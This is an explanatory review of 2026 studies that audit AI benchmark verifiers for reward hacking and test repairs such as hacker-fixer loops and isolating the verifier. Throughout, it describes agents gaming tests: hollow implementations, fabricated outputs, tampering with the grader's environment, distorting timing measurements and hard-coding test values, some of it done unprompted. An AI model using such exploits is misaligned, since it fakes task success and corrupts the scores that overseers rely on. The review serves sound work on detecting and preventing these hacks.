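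Some of these flaws do little harm alone. Open internet access, for example, matters only if there is something useful online. Flaws can also combine, as when an agent with unnecessary administrator rights shares an environment with the verifier.

### Why a few design flaws matter most

Wang and colleagues ran BenchJack on ten popular benchmarks, covering software engineering, web browsing, desktop computing and other work. It identified 219 distinct flaws and produced a working exploit for every benchmark. The exploits for nine benchmarks earned near-perfect scores without solving a single task. On the tenth, AgentBench, which mixes several kinds of task, the exploit worked on all 300 database tasks but not on the other 603 tasks.

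Most of the 219 flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. In a benchmark with 500 tasks, an agent could fake 8% of the score using 40 flaws that each affect a different task, or all of it using a single flaw in the shared scoring system.

In six of the ten benchmarks, the main flaw was a lack of isolation, trust in output the agent could alter, or both. In two others, the agent could access the answers, and in the remaining two, the verifier ran code the agent had supplied. An agent can exploit these flaws with little or no understanding of the individual tasks. Gaps in the scoring logic were also common, but an agent usually had to exploit them case by case.

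If agents can alter the record of the results, one exploit could give them near-perfect scores even on a benchmark with 500 excellent sets of tests. Near-perfect scores therefore don't mean that every task has a badly written test. Conversely, a benchmark with a well-protected scoring system may still contain hundreds of weak tests.

*TestJack* (2026) provides evidence of how common weak tests are. Its automated auditor takes solutions that have already passed, writes new tests from the task's stated requirements, and checks those tests against the reference solution before using them. The auditor rejected 1,545 of 4,487 passing runs (34.4%) on five coding benchmarks for violating a requirement, which lowered the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%. The designers of three of the five benchmarks had specifically tried to avoid weak tests.

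Many of the rejected solutions may have been honest mistakes, so 34.4% is not a rate of reward hacking. But a test that passes an honest mistake may also pass a deliberate shortcut. BenchJack's headline scores are a poor measure of this problem, because one flaw in the shared system can push the score close to 100%.

### Searching without the code

Agents usually can't read the verifier during training or evaluation, so Zhong and colleagues had their agents search for exploits without seeing it. They tested Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 on command-line tasks from five collections, including Terminal-Bench and SETA, a large, automatically generated set.

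*Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting dataset and how the team built it. They ran more than 40,000 attempts on 1,860 tasks, over 20 per task on average. On 395 of the tasks, at least one attempt appeared to be a hack. They then attacked those tasks more thoroughly and confirmed 331 as hackable.

The exploits were mostly simple. Around three fifths of the 3,632 recorded hacks were hollow implementations, which pass the tests but contain no meaningful logic, and nearly a third fabricated the expected output, with some overlap between the two. A smaller number were more elaborate, such as replacing system tools the verifier relied on. Bercovich and colleagues stress that the exploits were specific to each task and did not attack the harness. The blind agents mostly found weaknesses in individual tests, whereas BenchJack's most damaging finds were in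 the shared design.

Some models solved tasks honestly much more often than others, despite being told to cheat. On the confirmed tasks, Opus 4.6 hacked in 45% of runs and solved the task legitimately in 42%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro hacked in 69% and solved the task legitimately in 2%. Opus 4.6's lower hack rate is weak evidence that it was worse at finding exploits, because a run that ends in an honest solution doesn't show whether the agent could have hacked the task.

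### Why the published counts differ

Three papers based on this audit give different totals.

| Paper | Tasks examined | Hackable tasks | Hackable in Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bercovich and colleagues, April 2026 | 1,860 | 331 (18%) | 14 of 89 |
| Zhong and colleagues, June 2026 | 1,968 | 323 (16%) | 13 of 89 |
| Zeng and colleagues, October 2026 | 1,860 | 409 (22%) | 47 of 89 |

The original Terminal-Bench shares 88 tasks with version 2.0 and 20 with another of the collections. Counting these 108 tasks twice gives a total of 1,968, and counting them once gives 1,860.

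Double counting explains little of the rise from 16% to 22%, since 323 hackable tasks would still be only 17% of 1,860. The rest comes from 86 additional hackable tasks, all in the Terminal-Bench family, whose count grew from 85 to 171 while SETA's stayed at 238. In their account of the audit, Zeng and colleagues don't explain the increase. It does not seem to come from new attacks, because both papers report the same 3,632 hacks.

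Another result suggests that the lower figure was too low. Zhong and colleagues later ran a separate experiment on 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, 28 of which their audit had found hackable. Gemini 3.1 Pro made three new blind attempts at each task and passed the verifier at least once on 55.8% of them, or about 43 tasks. Some of those passes were probably honest solutions, since a judge model classed 10% of passing attacks in the experiment as legitimate, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 28 and 43. The October figure of 47 in 89 is much closer to this result.

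These counts describe the tasks at the time of the audit. Terminal-Bench has since moved to version 2.1, which, as Efroni notes, includes revisions to 28 of the 89 tasks after a community review.

### What sight of the verifier adds

Zhong and colleagues describe an exploit that blind agents missed. In KernelBench, agents write fast code for graphics processors, and the verifier compares the speed of each submission with that of a reference program. In one task, agents that could read the verifier noticed that they could also raise their measured speed-up by interfering with the reference program, and one obtained a reported speed-up of more than 90,000 times. Agents that could read the verifier used this kind of exploit successfully twice, but none did so in 49 blind attempts at the same task.

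A blind agent could in principle have had the same idea, and zero successes in 49 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%. Zhong and colleagues also don't say how many attempts the verifier-aware agents needed, so we can't tell from this one case how much the source code helps.

Zeng and colleagues measured the difference more directly. They had three models attack each of 102 unrepaired Terminal-Bench tasks three times without the verifier's code and three times with it. In a third condition, the agents didn't have the code but received descriptions of eight published exploit strategies. A judge model decided which of the passing attacks were hacks.

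Each cell below shows the attack success rate, followed in brackets by the share of tasks on which at least one of the three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Blind | Blind with published strategies | Verifier-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.9% (87.3%) | 95.4% (100%) | 99.3% (100%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.5% (68.6%) | 88.2% (99.0%) | 82.4% (98.0%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% (37.3%) | 23.2% (46.1%) | 83.3% (95.1%) |

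Having the source code helped every model, especially the one that did worst without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro with the code succeeded more often than Opus 5 without it. This supports Zhong and colleagues' argument that auditors should have the source code even when the agents they are guarding against will not. With the code, an auditor can find flaws that only a stronger model would find without it.

The table also shows that a blind search can miss many hackable tasks. Opus 5 exploited all 102 tasks at least once when it could read the verifier, so all of them were hackable if the judge was right. Three blind attempts by Gemini 3.1 Pro exposed only 37% of them, and Opus 5 missed about one in eight when it searched blind.

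Gemini's blind searches succeeded in 23.2% of attempts, and three attempts per task exposed 37% of the tasks. If the chance of success had been the same for every task, three attempts would have exposed about 55% (1 − 0.768³), so its successes were concentrated in the easier tasks. More attempts would probably expose some more, but some loopholes seem to be beyond what Gemini can find blind.

### Smaller models and unfamiliar exploits

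The training data for the models in these experiments may have included similar exploits. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes a test with kinds of exploit that the researchers had left out of fine-tuning, the additional training they gave the models. The researchers built about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit. Each kind has its own flawed verifier, and a secure verifier helps show whether a program that passed the flawed one really works.

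The researchers fine-tuned several open-weight models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When explicitly asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. The researchers had planted the exploits, so they could also count the ones the models missed, which is impossible when auditing an existing benchmark.

The 35% figure is for models that had just practised on other exploits and were given problem descriptions containing disguised clues. The clues made each exploit possible to work out, at least in principle. According to EleutherAI, fine-tuning mostly made the models more consistent at finding exploits they could already find when asked. In a few cases, a model found a kind of exploit only after fine-tuning.

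When they were not asked to find exploits, GPT-OSS still used them in about 25% of cases, while Qwen's rate fell below 5%. The two models were about equally good at finding exploits on request, so they differed mainly in how readily they used them unasked. An auditor could therefore use a model that rarely cheats in ordinary work, as long as it will search for exploits when asked.

These models are far smaller than those Zeng and colleagues tested, and an even smaller one, Qwen 3 4B, failed to find many kinds of exploit at all. The two experiments used different tasks and different kinds of help, so the gap between 35% and Opus 5's 70% does not isolate the effect of model strength.

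### Which loopholes will training find?

An audit may find many flaws, and a developer about to train a model will want to know which ones the model is likely to learn to exploit. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied this in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* for judge models that grade answers to maths problems. Some judges accept worthless answers, such as a single punctuation mark or just a claim to be correct.

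Their prediction rests on how GRPO works. Training can reinforce a worthless answer only if the model produces it and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiply the two rates to get what they call exposure:

exposure = how often the model produces the pattern × how often the judge wrongly accepts it

Suppose a judge accepts pattern A 90% of the time and pattern B 40% of the time, but the model produces A in 0.5% of its answers and B in 3%. In a training step with 256 answers, A would earn a reward about 1.2 times on average (256 × 0.005 × 0.9), and B about 3.1 times (256 × 0.03 × 0.4). Someone who audited only the judge would rate A the greater danger, but the model would probably learn B first.

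To test this, Lyu and colleagues had to make the worthless answers more common, because only 19 of the 174,760 answers sampled from their very small model (1.5 billion parameters) fitted any of the study's 14 patterns. They fine-tuned the model to produce each pattern at one of three rates, chosen without regard to which patterns the judges accepted. After recording their predictions, they trained it against seven judges in 36 main runs, including three controls without added patterns.

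In all 12 runs where the model learned to exploit the judge, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. Predictions based only on the judge's error rate would have been correct in six of those runs, and predictions based only on the model's habits in two. In six further runs, Lyu and colleagues added only two patterns, chosen so that exposure and one of the simpler measures gave different predictions. The prediction from exposure was correct in all six. It was also correct in three of the four runs in which they blocked one pattern by rule.

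The judge's error rate alone was nearly as good as exposure at separating the patterns that the model exploited at some point from those it never did. Given one randomly chosen pattern of each kind, exposure ranks the exploited one higher about 97% of the time, compared with 94% for the error rate. Exposure's main advantage is predicting which pattern the model exploits first. It predicts later exploitation less well, because in several runs a pattern that the judge accepted more often replaced the first one.

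All the exploitation occurred on hard problems. GRPO, in its full form, divides each answer's credit by the spread of scores in its group, so a rewarded answer gets more credit when few others are rewarded. In a group of eight, that credit is √(7(1 − q)/(8q)), where q is the share of answers that the judge accepts. The credit is about 1.9 when q is 20%, as on the hard problems, and about 0.7 when q is 64%, as on the easy ones. An accepted exploit on a hard problem changed the model more than twice as much as one on an easy problem would have.

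This is good evidence for how a small model comes to exploit a judge through short, known phrases. It is weaker evidence about agents that could build an exploit over many steps. The researchers had also added the patterns artificially, and the model exploited nothing in the three control runs. But the general point probably applies to agents too. If a model almost never stumbles on a flaw, exploiting it is unlikely to earn enough reward for training to reinforce it. An auditor with the source code will find some flaws of that kind, and counting how often the model tries each exploit during training could help decide which flaws to repair first.

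### How reliable is the search?

When agents can read the source code of current verifiers, they very reliably find at least one exploit per task. Zeng and colleagues ran the same comparison on 155 SETA tasks and 53 KernelBench tasks, also before repairs. Across all three collections, each model exploited between 91% and 100% of the tasks when it could read the verifier, and Opus 5 exploited all 310. The SETA result is partly due to selection, because Zeng and colleagues drew those tasks from the ones that the earlier audit had already found hackable. They did not select the tasks in the other two collections this way.

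Model strength matters more when agents search blind than when they have the source code. On Terminal-Bench, Opus 5's success rate was three times that of Gemini 3.1 Pro in blind searches, but only about a fifth higher with the source code. Results from one generation of models can therefore go out of date quickly.

Success also depends heavily on the kind of task. Without seeing the code, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 23% of attempts on Terminal-Bench and 51% on KernelBench. Seeing the code raised the KernelBench rate by only 13 percentage points. KernelBench's tasks share one verifier design, so an exploit that works on one is likely to work on many others. Terminal-Bench's tests differ from task to task, so an agent that can't see the code has to guess what each one checks.

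Advice about known exploits helps agents less reliably than access to the code. The published strategies doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on Terminal-Bench but had no effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro's. On KernelBench, a similar set of hints lowered Opus 5's rate from 93% to 68%. The hints may have led it to copy the listed strategies instead of finding easier ones itself.

Finding one exploit is also much easier than finding them all. In another KernelBench experiment, Zhong and colleagues had one agent search for exploits while another repaired each flaw the first one found. Searchers that couldn't read the verifier ran out of new exploits within two to five rounds. A searcher that could read it, in a setup where repairs also drew on work from other tasks, was still finding new exploits when the experiment stopped after 14 rounds.

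## How can a reported exploit be checked?

A passing score does not prove that an agent has found an exploit, because even an agent told to cheat may solve the task honestly, as Claude Opus 4.6 often did in the blind searches. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem with BenchJack, whose exploits do none of the work the tasks require, so any score they receive is unearned. Most audits of coding tasks cannot rule out honest solutions in this way, because they produce patches (proposed changes to a program's code). A patch that passes the tests may be a hack, an honest mistake or a correct repair.

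In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) runs each suspect patch alongside the reference solution and compares their behaviour to tell which patches are correct repairs.

### Comparing a patch with the reference

The main experiment used 49 bug-repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The attacker, Claude Sonnet 4, received the issue describing the bug, the tests that a repair had to pass, and the first 30 lines of the reference patch, labelled as the fix to avoid. For each task, it proposed up to three patches meant to pass the tests without resolving the issue. Rajan ran 127 of these patches through the benchmark's own harness.

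Patches that passed were then compared with the reference, first by text and then by behaviour. A patch that matched the reference, ignoring spacing and comments, was the true fix and not an exploit. To compare behaviour, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a short script, called a probe, that ran the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs and marked which of them the issue described. The probe ran twice on the reference, to remove inputs whose results varied by chance, and then once on each suspect patch. A patch counted as an exploit if its result differed from the reference's on any remaining input.

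In the sorting task described at the start, a probe might run the suspect program and the reference on 6, 2, 10. The program with stored answers would fail to return 2, 6, 10. A real sorting routine would return the same output as the reference even if their code looked completely different, so comparing the code is not enough.

### From 14 hackable tasks to 11

Of the 127 patches, 25 passed the tests, and they covered 14 of the 49 tasks. The first version of Rajan's paper counted all 14 tasks as hackable, or 28.6%. But five of the 25 patches matched the reference solution except for trivial differences in the text, and three tasks had no other passing patch. Removing those three leaves 11 hackable tasks, or 22.4%.

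The probes ruled out two more patches as exploits, since both patches behaved like the reference on every input. The number of hackable tasks stayed the same because each affected task also had a passing patch that behaved differently from the reference. That number falls further under stricter definitions of an exploit.

| What counts as an exploit | Patches | Tasks | Share of 49 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
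| Any patch that passes the tests | 25 | 14 | 28.6% |
| Passes and is not a copy of the reference | 20 | 11 | 22.4% |
| Passes and behaves differently on some input | 18 | 11 | 22.4% |
| Passes and looks like a clear hack to a human reader | 11 | 8 | 16.3% |
| Passes and behaves differently on a case the issue describes | 5 | 4 | 8.2% |

Seven of the 18 patches that behaved differently from the reference were borderline. One correctly handled an empty list, the only case the issue mentioned, while the reference handled any empty collection. That is hard to call cheating. But the strictest definition, which counts only failures on cases from the issue, probably excludes too much, because six of the 11 clear hacks matched the reference on every such case the probes tried and differed only on other inputs.

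### Why a hackability rate must name its attacker

Rajan repeated the attack on the same 49 tasks with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, running it three times with the excerpt from the reference and three times without.

| Attacker | Tasks with a passing patch, by run | Hackable tasks, by run | Average hackable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4, with the excerpt | 14 | 11 | 22.4% |
| Sonnet 5.5, with the excerpt | 32, 33, 31 | 28, 29, 28 | 57.8% |
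| Sonnet 5.5, without the excerpt | 22, 28, 22 | 14, 18, 15 | 32.0% |

The tests were the same throughout, so a figure such as "22.4% of tasks are hackable" depends on the attacker as much as on the tests. It also depends on the number of attempts. Sonnet 5.5 with the excerpt found 28 or 29 hackable tasks in each run, but 35 different ones across the three runs.

The excerpt helped Sonnet 5.5 pass more tasks overall, and a smaller share of its passes were genuine fixes. About 89% of the tasks it passed with the excerpt were hackable, compared with about 65% without it. Over three runs without the excerpt, 28 of its 91 passing patches (31%) were the reference fix, compared with 6 of 141 (4%) with it. Many of these fixes are small, so the shortest patch that passes is often the correct one, and an attacker that doesn't know the correct fix can easily write it by accident. The model may also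 have remembered some fixes from its training data, since SWE-bench Verified is public.

The 57.8% figure is more useful to someone repairing the tests, who has the reference and wants to find as many flaws as possible. The 32.0% figure is closer to what a model in training could find, since the model would not see the reference, although the attacker behind this figure could still read the tests.

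Pass rates may be easier to check than the exploits themselves, but they are a poor substitute when validating an audit. Rajan used 134 public submissions to SWE-bench to test whether ordinary models pass flagged tasks unusually often. The submissions passed the 14 tasks originally flagged 14.1 percentage points more often than other tasks of similar difficulty. However, random sets of tasks of the same difficulty produced a gap at least that large 8% of the time. Three of the 14 flags were also false, and removing them cut the gap to 7.6 points. For the 28 tasks in Sonnet 5.5's first run, the gap was 28.6 points, but most of it arose because these were tasks that models could pass at all, honestly or not.

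### Wrong fixes in training data

The same comparison works on patches from agents that nobody told to cheat. Rajan applied it to 5,016 public agent runs from the SWE-smith project, whose developers had used them to train an open coding model, SWE-agent-LM-32B. The developers kept each run because its patch passed the tests, so the tests acted as the reward.

The main audit compared 873 of these patches with their reference fixes, taking one patch per task. Of these, 530 (60.7%) behaved differently from the reference fix on at least one input, and 169 (19.4%) did so on a case the issue described. Claude Opus 5.5 then reviewed the 169 and judged 60 to be wrong fixes, 91 harmless variations, such as a different order of results, and 18 unclear. The tests had therefore rewarded a wrong fix in 6.9% of the 873 cases. One of the wrong fixes contained a special case for the exact value the test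 checked, and another loaded only 400 of the 589 components it was supposed to load.

Some of the wrong fixes may have been mistakes rather than hacks. Training would reinforce them either way, but the audit did not measure whether they had made the model worse.

The number of patches judged wrong also depends on the reviewer. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which did not see the first verdicts, agreed that 56 of the 60 were wrong and called another 32 wrong. The rate is 6.4% if both reviewers must agree and 10.5% if either is enough. No person labelled any of the cases, and models from the same family wrote the probes and did every review, so they may miss the same errors. The 873 patches came from only 12 of the collection's 123 code repositories, which Rajan did not choose at random, and the attack experiment's 49 tasks came from only two.

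Two other public training sets had lower rates. The first review judged 26 of 485 patches (5.4%) from R2E-Gym data to be wrong. A stricter procedure confirmed that 9 of 384 patches (2.3%) in Nvidia's Open-SWE-Traces were wrong. Because the procedures differed, the lower rate doesn't establish that Nvidia's data are cleaner.

### When different behaviour is not an error

The weakest part of this method is deciding whether a patch that behaves differently from the reference is wrong, which people find difficult too. The probes follow a technique from Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), whose paper *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* found that 29.6% of passing patches from three coding tools behaved differently from the reference. They examined 77 of these patches by hand and judged 22 to be certainly wrong and 4 to be correct. They could not decide on the other 51, mostly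 because the issue never specified the detail on which the patch and the reference differed.

*TestJack* tries to reduce this problem with a second agent. The auditor writes tests from the task's requirements, and the second agent judges each test against the instructions alone, so that a patch does not fail merely because it differs from the reference.

Some instructions have two reasonable readings. In one task, an agent had to add a flag showing whether a display was following its newest entries. The instructions did not define the flag's value when automatic scrolling was off. All 30 passing runs chose one reading, while the reference used the other. *TestJack* attributes such mismatches to unclear instructions, treating an unstated requirement as ambiguous if most models skip it. By this rule, 29 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE, a benchmark of newly written coding tasks, had unclear instructions.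 The rule can also miss real faults in the models' work, because models may all skip a clear requirement that no test rewards.

The result can depend heavily on how strictly auditors treat these cases. On DeepSWE, *TestJack* rejected 43.5% of the passing runs it examined, whereas Rajan confirmed 12 wrong patches among 1,344 passes, or 0.9%. In Rajan's probes, 542 of the 1,344 (40%) behaved differently on a requirement stated in the instructions. Two models screened these and both flagged 47 as wrong. A final model review of the 47 confirmed 12, classed 20 as harmless and left 15 undecided.

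The 40% is close to TestJack's 43.5%, so much of the gap probably comes from what each audit accepts as proof of an error. The two audits also covered different runs and versions of the benchmark, and Rajan excluded tasks that the maintainers had already fixed. The 0.9% is explicitly a lower bound. The 43.5% may be too high if many of its rejections rest on debatable readings. The obvious way to find out would be to have people label a random sample of the disputed patches, but nobody has done this.

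Auditors can at least report the cases they could not decide. Rajan used Sonnet 5.5 to attack 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro V2, a recently revised benchmark, and it produced a confirmed hack on 23. On another 35, a patch passed but the probes did not settle whether it was correct. This attacker therefore hacked somewhere between 23% and 58% of the tasks.

### Judge models, people and execution

A judge model is cheap enough to use on every run, and its verdicts can be accurate when the cases are clear. Zhong and colleagues manually checked the first 49 environments in which their judge had reported a hack and found no false positives. This result is still compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 6%, and the check did not cover runs that the judge had classified as honest. In EvilGenie, Gabor and colleagues found that GPT-5 wrongly flagged one solution and missed no known hacks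 on problems with sound tests. On the few problems with faulty tests, it wrongly flagged two solutions and missed two hacks, although most of these verdicts were arguable. The comparison included only 12 actual hacks, and people only spot-checked the solutions that no method had flagged.

Two judges can agree and still be wrong. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 judge the same runs, and they agreed on 93.6% of them. But each matched the human label in only 19 of 25 clear cases. That sample deliberately targeted disagreements, so the 76% match rate is not an estimate of their overall accuracy. Where the two judges agreed, people disagreed with them in 5 of 23 cases. Judges are also bad at predicting how code will behave. When Rajan asked one whether new tests would block known exploits, 30 of the 61 "yes" verdicts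 that could be checked by running the code were wrong.

Human reviewers can weigh context and intent, but they are slow and struggle with subjective cases. For *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), three software engineers reviewed generated examples of agents at work, some of which contained reward hacks. They accepted about 81% of the examples and mostly agreed with one another, but they rejected more in the subjective categories. A practical compromise is to have a model search the logs and people confirm what it finds, as CAISI did for every case of successful cheating it reported. This guards against false accusations but does not catch hacks the model missed, so CAISI describes its figures as detections by its tool, not as absolute claims about any model.

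Running the code gives the firmest evidence because anyone can repeat it. A test that the reference passes and the suspect patch fails proves that the two behave differently, but not why the agent wrote the patch. In one case from *TestJack*, a program had to count the records it failed to move, and the agent's patch always reported one failure. The benchmark's only relevant test contained exactly one such record. The patch could be a deliberate hack or the result of a careless reading of the instructions.

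Checking by execution also depends on the reference being correct. In 15 of the SWE-smith cases classified as harmless in the review, the agent's patch followed the issue more closely than the reference did. An auditor that trusts the reference can also miss a flaw. If the reference omits something the task requires, a valid test for it will fail on the reference, and the auditor will discard the test.

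The three methods therefore work best together. Execution should establish whether a patch behaves differently, since a judge that guesses at this is often wrong. A judge or a person then has to decide whether the difference matters, and people are most useful when models disagree.

### Why finding nothing does not prove a scorer sound

A search for exploits can miss many of them. Sonnet 4 found no exploit in 38 of the 49 SWE-bench tasks, but Sonnet 5.5 later exploited 35 of the 49, so at least 24 of those 38 tasks were hackable.

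Usually nobody knows how many flaws an audit should have found, but some audits can be checked against an independent list. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) compared its auditor's findings on Terminal-Bench 2 with 21 faults that the benchmark's maintainers had separately decided to fix. The auditor found 14 of them. Of its findings, 58.3% matched the list, which understates its accuracy because some of the others were real faults that the maintainers had not included.

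Using several models can help. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that five models together identified 83.3% of the faults that experts had corrected in a set of biology tasks. In a comparison by Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, the best single model found 54.2%. Experts miss faults too, so an auditor that found everything on their list might still have missed some. Both studies also included faults that make tasks unfairly hard, so these rates may not apply to exploits alone.

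A different search method can reveal flaws that attackers miss. Terminal-Bench-Science grades scientific results, such as fitted parameters and reconstructed maps. Rajan gave Claude Code, running Sonnet 5.5, one attempt of up to an hour at each task, with instructions to try at least three kinds of attack without reading the tests or tampering with the grading. The agent scored 0 on all 61 tasks that finished.

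Rajan then tested the graders without an attacker. A program damaged the correct outputs for 40 tasks in known ways, such as by scaling the numbers, adding noise, shuffling rows or deleting part of the data. It then fed the resulting 780 wrong answers to the real graders. Five of the 40 graders accepted some of them. Four tolerated errors well beyond the precision that the task specified. The fifth checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so it gave full marks even when other required values were missing.

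The agent had attacked four of these five tasks and failed to exploit any of the four. An attacker looks for an easier way to get a passing answer, whereas damaging a correct answer shows how wrong an answer can be and still pass. A grader with loose tolerances may be hard to exploit if even a roughly correct answer takes real work, but it will still reward an honest agent for a wrong result.

Testing a grader with damaged outputs also misses some exploits, because it can only show that the grader accepts wrong answers. In a separate experiment, an attacker that had read the verifier hacked one of 67 science tasks by regenerating the expected text instead of decoding it from the data. The answer was correct, so no test of the grader's tolerance for wrong answers would have exposed the exploit.

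## Do repairs based on these findings hold?

Repairs usually stop the exploit that prompted them, and the better ones make it much harder to cheat without seeing the verifier. Repairs are much less effective against agents that can read the repaired verifier, and some reject honest work.

### The hacker-fixer loop

Repairing a verifier once may leave other exploits open, so Zhong and colleagues search again after every repair. Their hacker-fixer loop uses three agents, each in its own isolated environment:

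1. The hacker tries to earn full marks without doing the task. It gets three attempts per round and sees summaries of its earlier failures. If all three fail, the loop stops and labels the task robust against that hacker.
2. The fixer studies the successful attack and edits a copy of the verifier to block it. If it decides that the hacker really solved the task, it leaves the verifier alone.
3. The solver attempts the task honestly against the edited verifier. If it passes, the edit becomes permanent. If not, the loop discards the edit and shows the fixer what went wrong.

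A KernelBench task from Zeng and colleagues, who built a later version of the loop, shows why one round is rarely enough. At one stage, the verifier checked that the submitted code gave correct results and then timed it. The hacker's code did the work during the check but not during the timing, so the fixer made the verifier check the timed results too. Every timed run had the same input, so the hacker's code then computed the answer once and reused it. The fixer responded by changing the input for each run.

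The loop repaired this task five times and stopped after three attacks in a row failed. Claude Opus 5 later found another way to distort the timing. "Robust" in these studies therefore means only that a particular hacker found nothing more within its budget.

### A repair that blocked honest work

The loop needs the honest solver because a fixer could defeat every attack by writing a verifier that accepts nothing. Something close to this happened on KernelBench, where Zhong and colleagues saved effort by running the reference solution instead of a solver agent. While blocking exploits, the fixer also blocked a standard way of submitting custom code for graphics processors, which the task's instructions demonstrate. The reference solution kept passing because it didn't use that method, but the final verifier rejected every honest submission from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7.

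One fixer noticed the problem in round 11 and narrowed the repair. But fixers working on different tasks shared their repairs, and the over-strict version came back from the other tasks in the next rounds.

Zhong and colleagues then showed the fixer an honest solution that the verifier had rejected and asked for the smallest change that would let it pass. The corrected final verifier accepted 98% of Gemini's honest solutions and 92% of Opus's, and still blocked all the test attacks. An earlier verifier, from round five, had blocked all of Gemini's new attacks but also rejected all of Gemini's honest solutions. After the same correction, it accepted 98% of the honest solutions and 61% of the attacks. A low attack success rate is therefore meaningful only if honest solutions still pass.

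### The June 2026 results

The hacker and fixer in these experiments were both Gemini 3 Flash, and Zhong and colleagues used stronger models to attack the repaired verifiers. To test known exploits, they gave the attacker descriptions of published strategies, 15 for KernelBench and eight for Terminal-Bench. They gave it no hints when testing for new attacks.

| Benchmark | What the agent attempted | Passed before repair | Passed after repair |
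|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench | Known exploits, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench | New attacks, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench | New attacks, Claude Opus 4.7 | 61% | 0% |
| KernelBench | Honest work, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 98% |
| Terminal-Bench | Known exploits, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal-Bench | New attacks, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 17% |
| Terminal-Bench | Honest work, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 65% |

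KernelBench was the easier case because its tasks share one verifier design, so a repair made for one task can protect the others. Zhong and colleagues tested the final verifier on a single task, using repairs from 13 other tasks and none from the task itself.

The KernelBench zeros apply to a fairly weak attacker. Zhong and colleagues collected the attacks once and rescored the same submissions after each round of repairs. They argue that this is fair because a blind attacker, which gets no feedback, would submit the same code whatever the verifier looked like. Their argument is reasonable, but the zeros don't cover agents that read the repaired verifier or learn from their scores.

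On Terminal-Bench, the repairs also made the verifiers stricter on honest work. In one task, the agent had to debug a statistical model, and the fixer added a check that compared the program's calculations with those of the reference. This caught programs that only pretended to work, but it also rejected honest solutions that changed the model legitimately.

Honest passes fell by about 14% in relative terms, while successes with known exploits fell by 22%. This difference is small, so it is weak evidence that the repaired verifiers could distinguish those attacks from honest work. The most effective of the eight strategies still worked in 73% of attempts. The result was better for new attacks, whose successes fell by 57%, about four times as much as honest passes.

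Repairing the verifier would not have been enough for some tasks. One task asked the agent to erase files by overwriting them several times. Inside the software container, the result looks the same as ordinary deletion, so the verifier can't tell whether the agent overwrote the files.

### Moving the verifier out of the agent's workspace

All eight known strategies for Terminal-Bench involve tampering with the environment in which the verifier runs. In their October 2026 study, Zeng and colleagues therefore moved the verifier to a separate container before starting the loop. When the agent finishes, the harness copies only a specified list of its output files into a fresh container and runs the verifier there.

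Zeng and colleagues made the list by running the reference solution and recording which files it changed. The fixer could then revise both the list and the verifier. Listing too many files can carry tampered ones across, while listing too few leaves out files that honest solutions need.

The loop ran for up to 15 rounds with GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model than those used to test the repairs. Each repair had to pass three checks. A reviewing model looked for changes that weakened the verifier or altered the task, known honest solutions had to pass again, and an agent without hints had to solve the task from scratch. In one case, all 11 honest solutions passed, but the agent's program needed a file that the fixer had just removed from the list, so the fixer restored it.

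The table shows how often Opus 5 succeeded per attempt on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks.

| State of the tasks | Honest work | Blind attack | Blind attack with published strategies | Verifier-aware attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| After separation only | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| After separation and the loop | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

Separation alone defeated most of the published strategies and more than half of the other blind attacks. It did almost nothing against agents that had read the verifier, because they could still submit output designed to satisfy its checks. The loop could not replace separation either. When Zeng and colleagues ran it without separation, the published strategies still worked in 82.0% of attempts at the end.

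The repairs also held against other models stronger than Luna. Blind success fell from 43.5% to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 23.2% to 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Luna could read the verifier while it searched for exploits. When Zeng and colleagues removed Luna's access, Opus 5's verifier-aware success rate after the repairs was 91.2% instead of 63.1%.

Searching again after each repair seems to help too. In a comparison, the fixer received up to 15 successful attacks at once and made a single repair, which had to pass the same checks. Opus 5's verifier-aware rate fell only to 83.3%. But the full loop also used more compute, so repeated searching may not explain the whole difference.

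Without the three checks, the success rate of verifier-aware attacks fell further, to 57.5%, but Opus 5's honest success rate also dropped, to 71.2%.

Opus 5's blind attacks succeeded 12.1% of the time on average, but all the successes came from 18 of the 102 tasks, where about two attempts in three worked. On the other 84 tasks, all three blind attempts failed. When Opus 5 could read the verifier, it exploited 71.6% of the tasks at least once.

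The other two collections show the same gap between blind and informed attackers. On KernelBench, Opus 5's blind success fell from 93.1% to zero, but with the verifier's code it still succeeded in 81.1% of attempts. On the SETA tasks, its success fell from 90.1% to 35.1% when blind and from 98.9% to 74.2% with the verifier's code. SETA also lost more honest passes, with Gemini's honest pass rate falling from 92.5% to 84.5%.

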